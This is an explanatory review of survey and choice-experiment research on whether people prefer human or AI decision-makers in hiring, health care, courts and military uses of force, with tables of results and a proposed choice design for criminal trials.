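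Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between hiring systems. Job seekers were 28.7 percentage points more likely to choose a system if a human decided after an AI made suggestions than if the AI decided alone. Cutting the share of qualified applicants wrongly rejected from 30% to 10% had a similar effect, 28.5 points. Wang and colleagues caution that differences between average effects aren't rates of substitution, so these results don't show that people would accept 20 points more error in return for a human decision. To find how much more error they would accept, a researcher has to estimate the weight people give to a human decision and divide it by the weight they give to each point of error.

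Average effects can still help separate objections to a system's performance from objections of principle. If applicants want safeguards only to correct mistakes, they should value the safeguards more when the system makes more mistakes. Wang and colleagues found that the value of a human review after a rejection stayed about the same whether the system wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants. They also found no evidence that human involvement gained value as errors rose, but for human involvement they couldn't rule out a change of more than five percentage points. This suggests that people value these safeguards for more than correcting errors. But the survey didn't include an error rate of 1%, and an applicant might stop caring about review at that level.

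*What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik, 2022) shows that the average effect can also point in the opposite direction to the majority's preference, so a positive effect doesn't mean that most people want the feature. This can happen because the average depends on how strongly people feel as well as which side they are on.

Refusers can easily cause this. For example, 100 people might choose between two options, each with a human or AI decider and high or low accuracy, combined at random. Sixty people always choose the more accurate option, and prefer the AI when accuracy is equal. The other forty always choose the human over the AI, and consider accuracy only when both options have the same decider. Everyone chooses at random if the options are identical.

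For the sixty, replacing the AI with a human lowers an option's chance of being chosen by 25 points, from 62.5% to 37.5%. For the forty, it raises the chance by 50 points, from 25% to 75%. The average effect is 0.6 × (−25) + 0.4 × 50 = +5 points in favour of the human, even though people would choose the AI by 60 to 40 if both were equally accurate.

A company can use the five points as an estimate of how much adding a human would increase the expected share of customers who choose its service, if rival services varied as much as the options in the survey. The figure doesn't show whether most people favour a human. A legislator who wants to know that should ask people directly whether they prefer a human when everything else is equal, and then whether they still would if the AI made far fewer mistakes.

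## Medical decisions: what choice experiments have found

By March 2026, researchers had published at least 27 studies, containing 28 discrete choice experiments, of how people weigh the features of AI in health care. Most surveyed the public, and the rest surveyed patients or health professionals. The experiments covered 30 uses of AI, such as screening for cancer and chatbots for mental health. In 17 of the 30, respondents gave the most weight to effectiveness, which usually meant accuracy.

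This count doesn't show that patients care more about accuracy than about having a doctor, because an attribute's weight depends on the range of levels in the survey, and the ranges differed a lot. Many of the experiments also had little to do with human control. For example, researchers often tested how an app presents its results, which was the least important attribute in nine of the 30 uses. None of the studies compared people's answers with their real choices, and only one experiment examined whether some respondents' answers were noisier than others'.

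Several experiments tested human control directly. They measured preferences in different units, such as dollars, days of waiting and shares of the total weight, and their results seem to conflict on whether people care more about performance or about having a human doctor.

### What people would pay to have a doctor involved

In June 2024, Lewandowska (2026), in *Valuing Digital Health*, asked 533 Australians to imagine having radiation therapy for cancer and to compare pairs of treatment centres that used different AI systems. In some centres the AI made suggestions and doctors approved the treatment, while in others the AI planned and delivered the treatment alone. The centres also differed in accuracy, cost, time until treatment and use of patients' data. Respondents would pay about $79 a visit to have doctors approve the treatment. This figure is probably in Australian dollars, as the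 survey's prices were, although some accounts give it in US dollars. Lewandowska based the survey's prices on an average out-of-pocket payment of A$69.78.

This is one of the more useful estimates because the survey described accuracy separately and the estimate falls within the range of extra charges people saw, which went up to A$100. But it is an average, and Lewandowska found four groups of people who traded off cost, speed and ethical concerns differently.

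Xu, Fu and Wang (2025), in *Preferences of Patients With Tuberculosis for AI-Assisted Remote Health Management*, surveyed 203 patients in the Chinese province of Hubei. The patients chose between services that would monitor them at home during their months of treatment. Compared with a service run mainly by AI, they would pay ¥23 more a month (about US$6 in purchasing power) for an AI service in which medical staff confirmed the results, and ¥26 more for one in which physicians made the decisions and used AI only as a tool.

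Even in the service run mainly by AI, staff could step in when necessary or for key decisions, so the ¥23 is what patients would pay for staff to always confirm the AI's results instead of intervening occasionally. The survey didn't test an AI that decides alone. It also didn't include accuracy as an attribute, so part of the ¥23 may be what patients would pay to avoid the mistakes they expected from AI. The amounts are also rough. If Xu and colleagues made the usual assumption that the weight patients give to cost follows a normal distribution, their estimates imply that about a quarter of the patients would rather pay more than less.

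Hong Kong residents valued a consultation with a human doctor much more than one with an AI in an experiment with 713 adults. Yim, Chung and colleagues presented it at a conference in November 2026 as *Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Consultations*. Respondents chose between consultations with a human clinician, an AI or both, which also differed in accuracy, waiting time, length, follow-up and cost. They valued a consultation with an AI alone at US$67 to US$158 less than one with a human, depending on the medical specialty. They disliked AI alone more where the medical risk was higher. They liked the combination of human and AI more than AI alone, but less than a human alone.

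Accuracy was still the most influential attribute in Hong Kong. The conference abstract doesn't give the range of accuracy levels tested, so we can't tell how much more accurate an AI would have to be before people chose it. Yim and colleagues also found three groups of respondents, and the group most averse to AI knew the most about it. Teaching patients about AI may therefore not make them more willing to use it, though some people in that group may have learned about AI because it already worried them.

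### What people would accept in days and minutes

In the Australian breast screening experiment, Pearce and colleagues measured preferences in days of waiting for a result. They compared three ways of using AI with a programme in which two specialists read every scan and both see the AI's results. The average respondent would need her result 10 days sooner to accept an AI in place of one specialist, 21 days sooner to accept an AI clearing the lowest-risk scans, and 39 days sooner to accept no specialist reading any scans.

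The 39-day figure is an extrapolation, because women currently wait about 14 days for a result. It means that no realistic saving of time would persuade the average woman to accept AI alone. She would also wait 28 days longer for an algorithm owned by the Australian health department instead of a foreign company that profits from it.

The weights that Pearce and colleagues published don't support their experiment's inclusion among the 17 uses in which effectiveness came first. Replacing two specialists with AI alone lowered a programme's utility by 1.153, while raising the AI's accuracy from better than 75% of radiologists to better than all of them added only 0.55 (25 points at 0.022 each). The human role therefore had about twice the weight of accuracy over the range in the survey.

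These averages combine groups with very different preferences. Accuracy mattered most to 40% of the women, who had no clear preference between two specialists and AI alone. Another 42% were strongly averse to AI, and for them the full improvement in accuracy offset only about a sixth of the loss from having no specialist. The remaining 18% are hard to interpret because they seemed to prefer less accurate AI in the model.

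Some of the 42% would accept AI alongside a specialist. After each choice, Pearce and colleagues asked respondents whether they would attend screening if Australia adopted the programme they had just picked. Every programme used AI in some way, and 12% of respondents said no each time. Some of them might have skipped screening even without AI, because refusals were more common among women who had never been screened. Among women who had been screened before, replacing one of the two specialists with AI reduced predicted attendance by 5.3%.

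Health professionals showed a similar split. Lewandowska, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence in radiation therapy treatment planning*, surveyed 82 Australian professionals, about half of them radiation therapists. On average, they would accept a system that worked without human intervention if it saved staff 32 minutes in planning each patient's treatment, and one that was less accurate than current practice if it saved 111 minutes.

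The largest saving in the survey was 60 minutes, so the 111-minute figure is also an extrapolation. The 32-minute figure doesn't describe a typical respondent either. Lewandowska and colleagues divided the sample into two groups, and the larger one, with 74% of respondents, had no statistically significant objection to a fully autonomous system. The other 26% objected strongly, and saving time had no significant effect on their choices. This second group had only about 21 people, so the estimates for it are uncertain. If the split is real, an autonomous system that saved half an hour would satisfy most of these professionals, but about a quarter would still be just as opposed to it.

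### Studies that put performance first

Wadley's University of Michigan article *The algorithm will see you now?* reports that accuracy outweighed every other attribute in a survey of 3,000 American adults. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) report the full results in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2024, they asked people to imagine having a rash that could be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. At a medical facility, a booth would photograph the rash and an AI would make an initial diagnosis. Each person saw six pairs of visits and chose one visit from each pair. All the visits used AI and cost the same.

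The table shows how much each feature raised the chance that people would choose a visit.

| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 |
| AI about as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 24.8 |
| AI about as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | 19.1 |
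| Clinician present | No clinician present | 18.4 |
| AI trained on data representative of the US population | No information about the data | 11.9 |
| Approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | No approval | 11.1 |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic, a leading hospital group | No certification | 11.1 |
| Certification by the local hospital | No certification | 7.8 |

Formal approval clearly mattered, but a clinician's presence mattered more than any single approval. The survey didn't specify what the clinician would do, so some respondents may have imagined a doctor who checked the diagnosis, and others someone to talk to about it. Nicholson Price, a law professor and one of the researchers, told Wadley that health systems shouldn't assume clinicians will have the time, training or skill to oversee the AI at every visit. Even if a patient gets the clinician she asked for, there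 may be no meaningful human control over the AI.

Accuracy also mattered most in *Preferences for Artificial Intelligence Clinicians Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021). The researchers surveyed people in China in 2017 and 2020, then compared 528 people from each survey who were similar in age, sex and education. Accuracy, which ranged from 60% to 100% across the options, accounted for 39% of the total weight in people's choices in 2017 and 41% in 2020. In both years, people preferred a joint diagnosis by a clinician and an AI to one by a clinician alone. This differs from the Hong Kong result, but the Hong Kong survey was about a whole consultation rather than just a diagnosis, and people may care more about who they talk to in a consultation.

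### Studies that put a responsible doctor first

Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021), in *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, found what looks like the opposite in Denmark. They asked 1,027 people which of three AI systems they would want a hospital to use for their own diagnosis or treatment, with the option to reject all three. Whether a physician or the AI was responsible for the decision accounted for 46.8% of the total weight in respondents' choices, followed by how well the decision could be explained (27.3%) and whether the system had been tested for discrimination (14.8%). Performance accounted for only 6.6%.

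Singaporeans ranked these attributes in the same order. Toh, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, gave an adapted version of the Danish survey to 596 people in 2023. Responsibility accounted for 31.5% of the weight, explainability for 27.7%, discrimination testing for 15.9% and performance for about 9%. Responsibility had less weight than in Denmark, but this doesn't show a cultural difference, because the Singaporeans answered later, after ChatGPT launched.

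Neither survey can separate a wish to have a doctor make the diagnosis from a wish to have someone answer for mistakes. An AI can't pay compensation or lose a licence, so some respondents may have taken "the AI system is responsible" to mean that nobody was. They may have objected to that without minding whether an AI made the diagnosis.

### Why the two results are compatible

Much of the apparent conflict comes from how bad the AI could be in each survey.

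| Experiment | Range of performance | What varied about the human | Which had more weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2017 and 2020 | 60% to 100% of diagnoses correct | A clinician, an AI or both make the diagnosis | Performance |
| United States | AI worse than a general practitioner to better than a specialist | A clinician is present or absent | Performance |
| Australia, breast screening | AI better than 75% of radiologists to better than all | Specialists read all, some or none of the scans | The human's role |
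| Denmark and Singapore | AI as good as a doctor to much better | A doctor or the AI is responsible | Responsibility |

Performance mattered most when the AI in a survey could perform badly enough to put patients off. In the other surveys, the AI was always at least as good as a doctor or better than most radiologists, and human involvement mattered more than performance. Ploug and colleagues left out worse systems because they expected hospitals not to use them, and they acknowledge that including them would probably have made performance matter more.

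The American results show how much this matters within a single survey. Improving the AI from worse than a general practitioner to better than a specialist added 32.5 points, but 19.1 of those came from reaching a general practitioner's level. Going from there to better than a specialist added only 13.4 points, less than the 18.4 points for having a clinician present. Going from a specialist's level to better than a specialist added 7.7. If Bracic and colleagues had used the Danish range, with the AI at least as good as a doctor, they would probably have reported that patients care most about having a clinician. These subtractions assume that the effects would have been the same in a survey with a narrower range.

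People therefore seem to want an AI that is at least as good as a doctor, but once it is, many value a human's involvement more than further gains in accuracy. This pattern holds on average, but 40% of the Australian women still put accuracy first when the AI was already better than most radiologists.

The wording of the levels probably matters too. The Danish experiment described its best AI as "significantly better" than a physician, which one respondent might take to mean a few extra correct diagnoses and another a dramatic improvement. People may give accuracy more weight when they can see what they would lose. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* describes British citizens' juries, in which ordinary people discuss a policy question. The jurors had to choose between a more accurate AI and one that was easier to explain, and for health care, 86% to 92% chose the more accurate one. Dermatology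 patients in a survey described in the same article gave explainability more weight than accuracy, 26.6% compared with 20.6%.

A regulator deciding whether to require a doctor will mostly be considering systems that already perform as well as doctors, so the Danish range is more relevant than the American one. But most of these surveys asked people about their own care, not about a rule for everyone.

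### What older answers still show

AI can now be much better than doctors at some diagnoses. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) compared the company's system with generalist physicians on simulated cases that required asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases, the system made the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

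These gaps of 47 and 33 percentage points are very large compared with what most respondents had to consider. The Chinese survey is an exception, because it could pair a clinician who was right 60% of the time with an AI that was always right. The other surveys used descriptions such as "better than a specialist", which could mean an advantage of one percentage point or 40. Answers to those surveys don't show whether respondents would still insist on a doctor if they knew it meant one more wrong diagnosis in every three emergency cases.

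AI's advantage also depends on the task. In breast screening, the Google system that Kelly and colleagues tested was only modestly better than the first human reader, so the Australian survey of women is less out of date than the diagnostic results might suggest. Microsoft's figures also have little relevance to monitoring tuberculosis patients at home, where a doctor may be valuable for reassuring patients and helping with side effects.

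Older estimates are easiest to reuse if the survey stated accuracy in numbers. A patient who would give up 20 points of accuracy to have a doctor should choose the doctor when the AI is 10 points more accurate, but switch to the AI if its lead grows to 33 points. This calculation isn't possible for the Chinese tuberculosis patients, because nobody knows how accurate they thought the AI was. If they now expect it to make fewer mistakes, they might pay less than ¥23 to have staff confirm its results, but only a new survey could show how much less.

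Some of the demand for doctors probably doesn't depend on doubts about AI's accuracy. In the Chinese surveys, 85% of respondents in 2017 and 91% in 2020 expected AI to surpass human clinicians one day, yet most people's choices favoured having a clinician involved. They may have doubted the AI of the time, so this doesn't prove a principled objection. The Danish results are more informative because respondents cared strongly about responsibility even though every system was at least as good as a physician.

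As AI improves, most of the remaining demand for doctors will come from people with very strong preferences and from refusers, who would reject AI however well it performed. These experiments measured such people poorly. The 42% of Australian women who were averse to AI and the 26% of radiation professionals who objected to autonomous systems might include many refusers or very few, because the surveys did not include an AI with an advantage as large as the one Microsoft found.

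Patients may not have to choose between a doctor and an accurate AI, because a doctor could use the AI's advice. But doctors sometimes overrule the AI when it is right, as the human readers did in the British screening study by Warren and colleagues, so leaving the final decision to a doctor can add mistakes. A new experiment should therefore state the error rates for a doctor alone, an AI alone and a doctor with AI advice. Patients could then decide whether having a doctor make the final decision is worth any extra mistakes.

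## Courts, sentencing and other legal decisions

Most of the evidence on AI judges comes from vignette experiments. Researchers randomly give each participant one version of the same court case, and the versions differ only in who decides it. Participants then rate how fair the procedure was. Because of the random assignment, a clear difference between the versions' average ratings shows that people care who the judge is.

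Vignette experiments don't show what people would give up to have a human judge, because participants never choose between two judges or accept more wrongful convictions to avoid an AI. Average ratings also don't show how many people would refuse an AI judge outright. An AI judge could score half a point less than a human on a seven-point scale because everyone marked it down slightly, or because one person in twelve gave it the lowest score and the human the highest while the rest rated the two equally.

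### The fairness gap between human and AI judges

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, told 1,710 Americans in September 2020 about a man called John Smith, who loses his case. Some people read that he failed to get a refund for a $2,500 camera, some that he was refused bail on a drugs charge, and some that he received the maximum sentence of 15 years for manslaughter. The researchers also randomly varied three features of the procedure:

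- The decision came from a human or an algorithm. The story presented both as highly competent.
- John either had a hearing or didn't. If an algorithm decided, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and the algorithm assessed his credibility and emotions.
- The decision was either interpretable or not. If it was, John could use a flowchart to work out how much each factor had counted.

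In March 2021 they repeated the experiment with 5,086 people, using only the bail case. The table shows how much each feature changed the fairness rating, which ran from 1 to 7.

| Change | 2020, three cases | 2021, bail only |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm instead of human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| Hearing instead of none | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| Interpretable decision instead of not | +0.31 | +0.30 |

Chen and colleagues call the difference in the first row the human-AI fairness gap. In the 2020 data, the gap was 0.35 points for the refund, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for sentencing. Chance could easily explain the variation among these three gaps, but the study was too small to rule out a much larger gap for sentencing than for the refund.

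Fairness ratings are a poor measure of demand for human judges. People rated an algorithm that gave John 15 years in prison at about 4.4 for fairness, and a human arbitrator who refused him a refund at 3.6. They probably thought he deserved the refund, so the ratings don't show that they prefer machines in criminal courts to humans in consumer disputes.

In the bail study, a hearing and an interpretable decision together raised perceived fairness by about as much as using an algorithm lowered it. People rated an algorithm with both about as fair as a human judge with neither, which Chen and colleagues call algorithmic offsetting. But human judges gained about as much from the same improvements, so a human with both still scored roughly half a point higher than an algorithm with both. Offsetting could work where officials now decide cases on paper without explaining their decisions. It would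 help less in criminal trials, where defendants already have a hearing. The results may also be out of date, because an AI can now question a defendant and respond to the answers, and nobody knows whether people would find that fairer than a computer that only transcribes what the defendant says.

### Wanting a judge or wanting what judges provide

People may want a human judge as such, or they may want the careful and accurate decision they expect a human to make. Chen and colleagues tried to separate these motives by asking people what they believed about the judge in the story and estimating how much of the bail gap came from each belief. Expecting a less accurate decision accounted for 29% of the gap, and expecting less thorough consideration of the facts accounted for 27%. Doubts about whether the judge understood John's perspective accounted for 12%, and doubts about whether John could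 voice his arguments accounted for 2%.

If these estimates are right, more than half of the gap reflects objections to performance and should shrink as evidence grows that AI judges perform well. About 30% remains unexplained. It could reflect a wish for a human judge regardless of performance, or something the researchers didn't ask about, such as accountability. But the estimates rest on a strong assumption that Chen and colleagues admit they can't verify. Someone who dislikes the idea of an AI judge may call it both unfair and inaccurate, and the analysis would then wrongly treat the belief about accuracy as the cause. The hiring experiment by Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt is better evidence because it varied the error rate directly. It found that the value of a human review barely changed with the number of mistakes.

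Giving reasons seems to matter a great deal. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed 4,250 people in Germany three official letters, each turning down a request. An asylum seeker wanted to move closer to his sister, a mother wanted a bilingual daycare place, and a student wanted to join a master's programme. The letters either carried an official's signature or stated that the decision was fully automated. They also differed in the reasons they gave:

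- no reason
- a statement that the decision followed the applicable regulations
- the general rule for such decisions
- the rule and the cause of this refusal, for example that the daycare centres the mother had named were full
- the rule and what would have changed the result, for example that she could have had a place if she had considered centres further away

Automated decisions scored at least 0.47 points lower than human ones on a seven-point scale when people were given no reason or only a general one, and about 0.2 points lower when the reason was specific to the case. This smaller gap almost disappeared for university admission but remained clear for daycare. An automated refusal with a specific reason scored at least half a point higher than a human refusal with no reason.

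In the German study, specific reasons helped automated decisions more than human ones, whereas interpretability in the American study helped both about equally. This is possibly because the German letters stated the reason, while John Smith only had the means to work it out. The "human" in the German study was also only a signature, so the results don't show what people would think of an official who had met the applicant. Being refused a daycare place is also much less serious than a prison sentence.

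Even the statement about applicable regulations raised ratings by 0.3 to 0.4 points, although it contained no information about applicants' individual cases. A government that judged its procedures only by such ratings could raise them without treating anyone more fairly.

### Judges who use AI

An AI is more likely to advise a judge than to replace one, at least at first. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, asked 264 people to rate a legal decision made by a human, an AI or both together. Ratings were significantly lower for the AI alone, but similar for the human and the combination. This is only weak evidence that people don't mind judges using AI, because the groups were small. With about 88 people per group and ratings as spread out as those in the study by Chen and colleagues, the margin of error would be more than half a point on a seven-point scale,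 so a moderate penalty for using AI could go undetected.

A larger American study did find a small penalty for judges who used AI. *Public Perceptions of Judges’ Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making* (Fine, Berthelot and Marsh, 2025) surveyed 900 people about bail and another 900 about sentencing, with roughly equal numbers of Black, Hispanic and White participants. Each read about a judge who relied on expertise alone, one who combined expertise with an AI tool, or one who relied fully on the tool. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average ratings for procedural justice were 3.44 for expertise alone, 3.35 for the combination and 3.21 for full reliance on the tool.

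These differences look small partly because most of the questions were about judges in general, and one story is unlikely to change anyone's view of them. Participants also picked words to describe the decision they had read about, and Fine and colleagues added a point for each positive word and subtracted one for each negative word. Judges who used only their expertise scored 7.2, those who also consulted an AI scored 5.6, and those who relied on it fully scored 1.4. Even the judge who relied fully on the AI was still officially in charge, so people seem to notice when a human is involved in name only.

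The procedural justice ratings also differed by race.

| Decision | How the judge decided | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail | Expertise alone | 3.48 | 3.36 | 3.38 |
| Bail | Expertise and AI | 3.36 | 3.33 | 3.38 |
| Bail | AI alone | 3.09 | 3.21 | 3.15 |
| Sentencing | Expertise alone | 3.59 | 3.44 | 3.41 |
| Sentencing | Expertise and AI | 3.32 | 3.37 | 3.37 |
| Sentencing | AI alone | 3.49 | 3.09 | 3.21 |

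Black participants rated a judge who left sentencing to an AI almost as highly as one who used only expertise. Fine and colleagues suggest that Black participants may see AI as a way to limit judges' discretion, and so their bias. But the same explanation should apply to bail, where Black participants gave the judge who relied on AI the lowest rating in the table. The three groups hardly differed in their ratings of judges who combined expertise with AI. Each figure comes from only about 100 people, and different people answered about bail and sentencing, so the pattern needs a larger study before anyone bases policy on it.

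Two other projects study how far judges may go in using AI. Bentsen and Johannesson, in *Would People Reject AI Judgments as Being Procedurally Unfair?*, use a representative panel of Norwegians to compare AI that supports a judge with AI that decides independently. They also vary whether the system can explain itself. Glavina, in *How Much AI in Courts is Too Much?*, uses a conjoint experiment to study when people trust AI in court decisions. Their conference abstracts describe the questions but give no results.

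### A choice experiment on bail

Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, surveyed 9,030 American adults in 2022. About half answered questions about bail, and the rest about bank loans. In the bail survey, 1,567 people chose ten times between a human judge and an algorithm. Each option came with three percentages, all between 10% and 50%: the percentage of defendants who committed a crime after being wrongly released, and the percentages of low-risk white and low-risk minority defendants who were wrongly held in jail.

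People chose the human judge 53.8% of the time and the algorithm 46.2%, a difference of 7.6 points. They would have chosen the algorithm about as often as the judge if its crime rate had been eight points lower. Because people differed a lot, this doesn't mean that a typical person would accept eight points more crime to keep a judge. The judge's lead was 12.7 points among Republicans and 4.5 among Democrats.

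Across the whole bail survey, wrongful detention mattered to people at least as much as crime. Each extra point of crime made them 1.1 points less likely to choose an option. An extra point of wrongful detention reduced that likelihood by 0.6 points if it affected white defendants, 0.8 if it affected minority defendants, and 1.4 if it affected both. Narrowing the gap between the two groups' error rates had so little effect that even closing it completely couldn't have offset the preference for a human.

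The results suggest that few people refuse algorithms outright in bail decisions. If everyone except the refusers had chosen the judge half the time, refusers would make up 7.6% of the sample. The true share could be higher, because some people leaned towards algorithms and would have cancelled out refusers in the average. Bansak and Paulson have published their data, so another researcher could count the people who chose the judge all ten times.

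After making their choices, respondents said whether they thought judges or algorithms perform better in the real world. Those who thought judges were both fairer and better at keeping crime down had chosen the human 63% of the time, and those who thought the same of algorithms had chosen the algorithm 56% of the time. Some may have doubted the percentages in the survey and relied on their own beliefs instead. Others may have adjusted their stated beliefs to fit their choices.

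The experiment also left out hearings, explanations of decisions, appeals and judges who take advice from AI. Respondents may have assumed that a judge would listen to the defendant and an algorithm wouldn't. If so, part of the 7.6 points reflects a desire for a hearing.

### The defendant's preference and the public's

All of these studies asked people about someone else's case. *Judged by Robots* (Locci and Massoni, 2025) instead let rule-breakers choose who would punish them, with real money at stake. In each round, four players received 200 points each and decided how many to put into a shared project. Anyone who put in fewer than 200 had to pay a penalty, and chose whether a computer or a fifth player acting as judge would set it. At the end, the researchers paid out one round chosen at random.

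Rule-breakers preferred the computer to the human judge when they had contributed little and didn't know how severe the penalty would be. In one version, a player who had contributed 100 points would lose either 95 or 150, a difference of about €2. The computer chose between the two penalties with equal probability, so the player would lose 122.5 points on average. Players would expect to lose more with the human judge if they thought the judge was more likely to pick the harsher penalty, and those who had contributed little had reason to think so.

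Players could choose the computer without believing that computers ought to judge people. They rated human and computer penalties as about equally fair, except that they thought a human who chose the milder penalty was fairer. People sometimes prefer a machine for decisions other than punishment, too. *Ruled by Robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024) describes a redistribution experiment in which over 60% did.

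A guilty defendant's preference for a lenient judge is a poor reason to give him one. If defendants could choose between a human and an AI judge, the guilty would choose whichever was more lenient, and victims would have no say. An innocent defendant has a much stronger claim, because she wants the judge least likely to convict her wrongly. Everyone who paid a penalty in the game had broken the rule, so the game had no innocent defendants.

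The public has a claim to a say in which legal decisions humans keep, because it pays for the courts and suffers from crime. It may also care about deterrence. In an experiment reported in *Perceptions of Justice* (Grolleau, Mungan and Mzoughi, 2025), participants thought the same punishment would deter people more if it came from an AI, although the difference was significant in only one of two scenarios. But most people don't expect to stand trial, and may care too little about wrongful convictions among people unlike themselves.

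The public's preference should probably carry more weight than the defendant's in deciding whether a human or an AI judges a case. The defendant should probably have more say over what the judge owes him, such as a hearing, reasons and a chance to appeal. He can want these whether guilty or innocent, and granting them takes little from others except time and money. This leaves aside any legal right he already has to a human decision.

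### A choice design for a criminal trial

A choice experiment can separate the wish for a human judge from the wish for a proper procedure by varying both the judge and the procedure. Respondents could choose between the two courts described below, which try people accused of theft.

| Attribute | Levels |
|---|---|
| Who decides the verdict | A judge without AI; a judge who sees an AI's opinion; an AI that a judge can overrule before the verdict; an AI alone |
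| Hearing | The defendant speaks to whoever decides; the defendant can only send a written statement |
| Reasons | None; the legal rule; the rule and the facts that decided this case |
| Appeal | To a panel of judges; to a different AI; none |
| Innocent people convicted, per 1,000 defendants | 10; 20; 40; 80 |

The introduction should state that both courts acquit the same number of guilty people. Offering an appeal to a different AI shows whether people who value an appeal want a human to hear it or only want the verdict checked.

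Suppose that, in the results, having a judge instead of an AI alone has a weight of 0.6, a hearing 0.5, specific reasons 0.4, and each extra wrongful conviction per 1,000 defendants −0.03. If both courts offer the same hearing, reasons and appeal, people would on average accept up to 20 more wrongful convictions per 1,000 defendants to have a judge (0.6 / 0.03). But they would prefer an AI that gives a hearing and specific reasons to a judge who gives neither, even with up to 10 more wrongful convictions per 1,000 ((0.5 + 0.4 − 0.6) / 0.03).

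The researcher should also test whether people value reasons more when an AI decides, as the German results suggest. In the pair that tests for refusers, the AI should offer a hearing, specific reasons and an appeal to judges, and should convict 10 innocent people. The judge should offer none of these safeguards and convict 80 innocent people.

Half the sample should choose a court for the whole country, and the other half should choose one while imagining that the police have wrongly accused them. Each half again needs about 500 people. If people who imagine being accused care less about having a judge and more about avoiding wrongful convictions, a legislator who follows the first half's answers would give innocent defendants a court they wouldn't choose.

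## Military decisions and the use of force

Once launched, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human input. Some already exist, such as Israel's Harpy, which flies until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it. The people who launched it can't stop the attack. Researchers have asked the public about such weapons for more than a decade, and early on they disagreed about how to ask.

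### The dispute over how to ask

In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed 1,000 Americans through the polling company YouGov. She asked them, without describing a scenario, to rate their support for autonomous weapons on a five-point scale and explain their answers in their own words. About 55% were opposed. In an article for the website Good Authority, Carpenter reports that strong opposition was the most common answer and that most opponents gave moral or humanitarian reasons. Some wrote that machines have no conscience or empathy, and others worried about civilians or about who would be held responsible for deaths. Supporters mostly wrote about keeping American troops safe.

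Another political scientist, Michael Horowitz, published an experiment in 2016 in which some people got no context about autonomous weapons. Others read that the weapons would protect American soldiers, or that they were or weren't more effective than other weapons. The people who got no context were opposed, much like Carpenter's sample, but opposition was lower among those who read that the weapons would protect soldiers or work better. Horowitz concluded that opposition depends on context, and that it was too early to say these weapons offend "the public conscience", a standard in the Martens Clause of the laws of war.

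Carpenter objected that Horowitz had asked people to consider only immediate military need and to ignore civilian deaths and the gradual dehumanisation of war. She thought this measured what people find expedient, not their consciences. Horowitz objected that her question doesn't separate opposition to autonomy from opposition to weapons in general, so someone who opposes all weapons counts as an opponent of autonomous ones. He also doubted that people can always put their moral feelings into words.

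Both results can be right. Carpenter measured how people react when they supply their own assumptions about the weapon, and Horowitz showed that some of that opposition disappears when the assumptions change. But Horowitz described a benefit without saying how many civilians might die, so his results can't show how people would weigh one against the other. A researcher would have to vary the harm to civilians as well to measure that.

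### Nine countries and six military uses

*Beyond Killer Robots*, by Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, covers a wider range of military uses of AI. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries for the paper between January and March 2026. Respondents rated six uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). Three uses involved lethal force and three didn't, and within each group the AI's role ranged from analysing information to acting on its own.

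| Country | Finding supply routes in satellite images | Recommending evacuation routes | Controlling drones that jam communications | Identifying targets for air strikes | Suggesting attacks during combat | Destroying enemy units without human intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.94 | 4.71 | 4.67 | 4.45 | 3.89 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 5.10 | 4.91 | 4.92 | 4.80 | 4.15 |
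| Finland | 5.04 | 5.02 | 4.98 | 4.93 | 4.58 | 4.22 |
| United States | 5.22 | 5.15 | 4.99 | 4.85 | 4.83 | 4.31 |
| France | 5.39 | 5.08 | 5.06 | 5.03 | 4.93 | 4.42 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 5.10 | 5.14 | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.65 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.20 | 5.21 | 5.22 | 5.12 | 4.87 |
| China | 5.50 | 5.47 | 5.52 | 5.41 | 5.40 | 4.98 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.33 | 5.36 | 5.38 | 5.28 | 5.06 |

The weapon that destroys enemy units without human intervention, which the survey described as a defence system, had the least support in every country. Its average was 0.22 points (Taiwan) to 0.65 points (Germany) lower than the average for an AI that suggests attacks, but only the British average fell below 4, the middle of the scale.

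None of the six descriptions mentions a lethal AI that acts unless a human steps in. The survey therefore can't show whether people would be content with an officer who can stop an attack or would want an officer to order it.

Respondents also rated their agreement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Average agreement ranged from 5.49 out of 7 in China to 6.17 in Germany. In Spain it was 6.09, yet Spaniards gave the autonomous weapon an average of 4.87, so many of them must have endorsed both the principle and a weapon that seems to break it. Agreeing with "never" in a poll therefore doesn't show that someone would refuse such a weapon. These respondents may have thought that a defence system remains under human control if an officer switches it on, or they may have agreed with the principle without considering what it would rule out.

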